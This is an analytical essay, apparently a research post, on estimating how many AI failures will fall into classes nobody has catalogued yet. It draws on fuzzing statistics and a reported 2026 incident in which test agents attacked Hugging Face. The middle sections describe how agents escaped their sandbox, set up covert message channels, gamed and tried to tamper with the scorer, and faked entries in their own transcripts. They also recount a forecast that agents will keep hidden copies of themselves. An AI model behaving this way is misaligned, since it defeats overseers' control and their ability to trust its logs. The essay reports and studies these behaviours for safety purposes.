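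Böhme expected the problem to fade in long runs, because a fuzzer that rarely finds anything new has little to learn from and behaves much like one that never learns. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the standard estimators "systematically and substantially" understate the risk while the fuzzer is still learning. An engineer who stops testing when the estimate looks acceptable might need a run many times longer, sometimes orders of magnitude longer, to reach that level of risk. The paper proposes new estimators that account for the learning.

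The bias fades in fuzzing because the program stays the same and the fuzzer eventually exhausts the nearby discoveries. It may not fade for attackers, who face new products and defences every year.

Hardening can raise the share of incidents that belong to new classes even if it doesn't push attackers to invent anything. Suppose the developer expects 7.5 of the next 100 incidents to belong to new classes, and a defence then stops a class that would have made up 50 of them. If everyone behind those 50 gives up, the same 7.5 incidents make up 15% of the 50 that remain, which is the composition effect described at the start. If the blocked attackers instead cause ten incidents of new classes, new classes account for 17.5 of 60 incidents, or 29%. Only the increase from 7.5 to 17.5 is displacement towards new classes. An estimate made before the defence would have predicted neither share.

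In the extreme case, defenders close each class completely after its first incident, so every class appears exactly once. Good–Turing then estimates a 100% chance that the next incident will belong to a new class, however few incidents there are. For this reason, Böhme excludes from his method a kind of testing tool that deliberately takes a new path with every input.

The estimate can also be too high when the things being counted depend on each other, a problem that *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) examines. If one piece of code runs only after another, a single unusual input can reach several new pieces at once, and counting each as a separate discovery overstates how much is left to find. The same problem arises with FORCEDENTRY, a single attack that supplied both of the novel zero-days of 2021.

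### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can build an exploit for a given flaw, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to have no contact with the internet or each other.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of the AI evaluator METR and Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research found that one agent had set up a message board inside an internal service meant for downloading software. About 1,200 agents later used it. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined the attack.

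Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the agents took less than four hours to find a way to produce the right answer to any task without solving it. But they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject such answers, and they then spent days trying to alter the transcripts, tamper with the scorer or replace the programs they had to attack. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer.

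The table breaks the incident into its parts, because some of them had been familiar for years and others surprised the investigators.

| What the agents did | Earlier description | Novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Cheated to get a high score | OpenAI published work on this a decade ago | None |
| Got out of the test environment | METR and Anthropic had reported similar cases | None |
| Used leaked credentials and software flaws | Human attackers do the same | New bugs |
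| Exchanged messages secretly | OpenAI staff saw it in May | New to the investigators |
| Attacked another company as a group | None known, according to OpenAI | Possibly a new class |
| Faked entries in their own transcripts | No sophisticated cases that Cotra knew of | New technique, possibly a new class |

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) lists five things she had not expected: the number of agents, their secret messaging, their interest in the scorer, their willingness to help each other, and their efforts to manipulate logs. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. Six months earlier, she writes, a typical publicly documented case involved a single agent editing its tests or opening an answer file.

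Greenblatt reports that more than 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained a fake entry, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. All the examples the investigators saw were small, crude tests that were easy to notice. However, Cotra says the investigators discovered the practice only on the second-to-last day of their investigation, and more extensive fakes would have been harder to spot.

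A commenter on Cotra's post gave a simpler description, in which the agents were trying very hard to complete their tasks, and communicating, hiding information and influencing the scorer helped them do so. On this view, the whole incident could be classed as reward hacking, with nothing new in it. A more detailed list of classes would add at least one, for groups of agents that attack together. It might add two or three, but these would all come from one event, so counting them separately would repeat the mistake of counting FORCEDENTRY twice.

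### Failures that people had seen but not acted on

Some people at OpenAI knew about the secret messaging before the public did. On May 12, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file left a note in the download service asking other agents to upload it. By May 26, agents were using a flaw in the service to reach the internet, partly with information from such notes. Around the same time, an internal team noticed the messaging and the forbidden internet access. OpenAI says the people responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't grasp the importance of the messaging in early July.

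OpenAI had other warnings. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. On July 4 the agents' activity crashed the download service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs. The staff best placed to prevent a failure can therefore know about it even when no published list includes it. If OpenAI had published the May incidents, the messaging would have been in the catalogue before July.

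The sources attribute the attack to impossible tasks, models trained to be persistent, and the influence of messages from other agents. They do not name hardening as a cause, but two parts of the record resemble displacement.

On July 5 and 6, after finding that agents had taken control of the download service, OpenAI blocked the paths they had used and restricted the requests they could make. On July 8, agents in a new set of tests began passing notes by hiding them in folder names instead of in files. The change followed the block, but these were different agents, and OpenAI doesn't attribute their choice to the restrictions. Later that week agents also used another previously unknown flaw in the service to reach the internet.

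In the second case, the agents already had answers but wrongly thought the scorer would reject them, so they tried to falsify the evidence it would examine. This was the most novel behaviour in the incident. It is an example of the nearest unblocked strategy, but no real defence blocked the agents, so the case is weak evidence of how often real safeguards push agents toward new behaviour.

The other incidents from the same period look more familiar. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports, citing METR, that Anthropic's agents had also escaped sandboxes to cheat on tasks. Developers had described both kinds of behaviour before. The article adds that METR had documented dozens more cases of misbehaviour across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate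 the worst. The logs would provide the list of cases that a Good–Turing estimate needs.

### The case that uncatalogued failures will dominate

Developers test for and train away the failures they know about, so the remaining failures should increasingly be ones they don't know about. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but that some still get through as models become more capable and training tasks more complex.

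If three of 40 incidents belong to new classes, and the number of new ones stays the same, the 37 familiar ones would have to fall by more than 92% before the new ones outnumbered them. In the best-documented software example, Android's memory bugs fell by 84% in five years.

AI systems also change faster than most software, and each new ability may bring failures that earlier lists had no reason to include. OpenAI trained its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and believes this is where agents got the idea of using improvised channels when the tool was switched off. Its review of past training also showed that agents increasingly probed the systems around them during one of the runs that produced the main model in the attack. Training had sometimes rewarded this. Good–Turing estimates are too low when the chance of a given failure rises while developers are collecting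 cases, as it did here.

Monitors check mostly for known failures, which strengthens this argument. OpenAI found many of the earlier examples only after the attack, when it knew what to look for and searched old training records.

### The case against

Old kinds of failure keep coming back. Reward hacking has been a research topic for at least a decade, and OpenAI says it is present in all current frontier language models. In software, 41% of the zero-days of 2022 were variants of earlier flaws. Attackers have little reason to search for new methods while familiar ones still work, and the same holds for models trained to maximize a score.

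Familiar attack methods work because defences are incomplete. OpenAI gave many agents the same credentials for the download service and let a test continue after an alert. It later measured how readily models attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the instructions and software surrounding its public chatbot could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. Its automatic reviewer, which was not running during the tests, would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI also concludes that the basic rules of security, such as giving each program as little access as possible, still apply to groups of agents. An existing defence may therefore stop a failure that nobody has catalogued. But OpenAI made these measurements itself, after the event and on a kind of attack it had just studied.

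Existing catalogues are also broad. "Reward hacking" covers everything from editing a test to breaking into another company, so few future incidents will fall outside the list. This is the weakest part of the argument, because a category helps with prevention only when it is specific enough for developers to check for it. OpenAI listed reward hacking but didn't anticipate hundreds of agents cooperating to fool a scorer.

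Counting incidents favours the case against, at least for now. Most of the July incidents involved known behaviour, and developers are far from eliminating known failures. But some incidents do more harm than others. If one incident in twenty belonged to a new class, and such incidents did ten times as much damage because nobody had prepared for them, they would cause about a third of all the damage, though nobody has measured the real ratio.

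Large-scale cooperation was the unfamiliar part of the July attack and also what made it serious. Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached milestones that individual agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Cotra, one of the investigators, thinks that another jump of the same size could lead agents to try to keep a hidden copy of themselves running inside an AI company, and that they will probably be able to do so within six months. She describes this forecast as her personal view.
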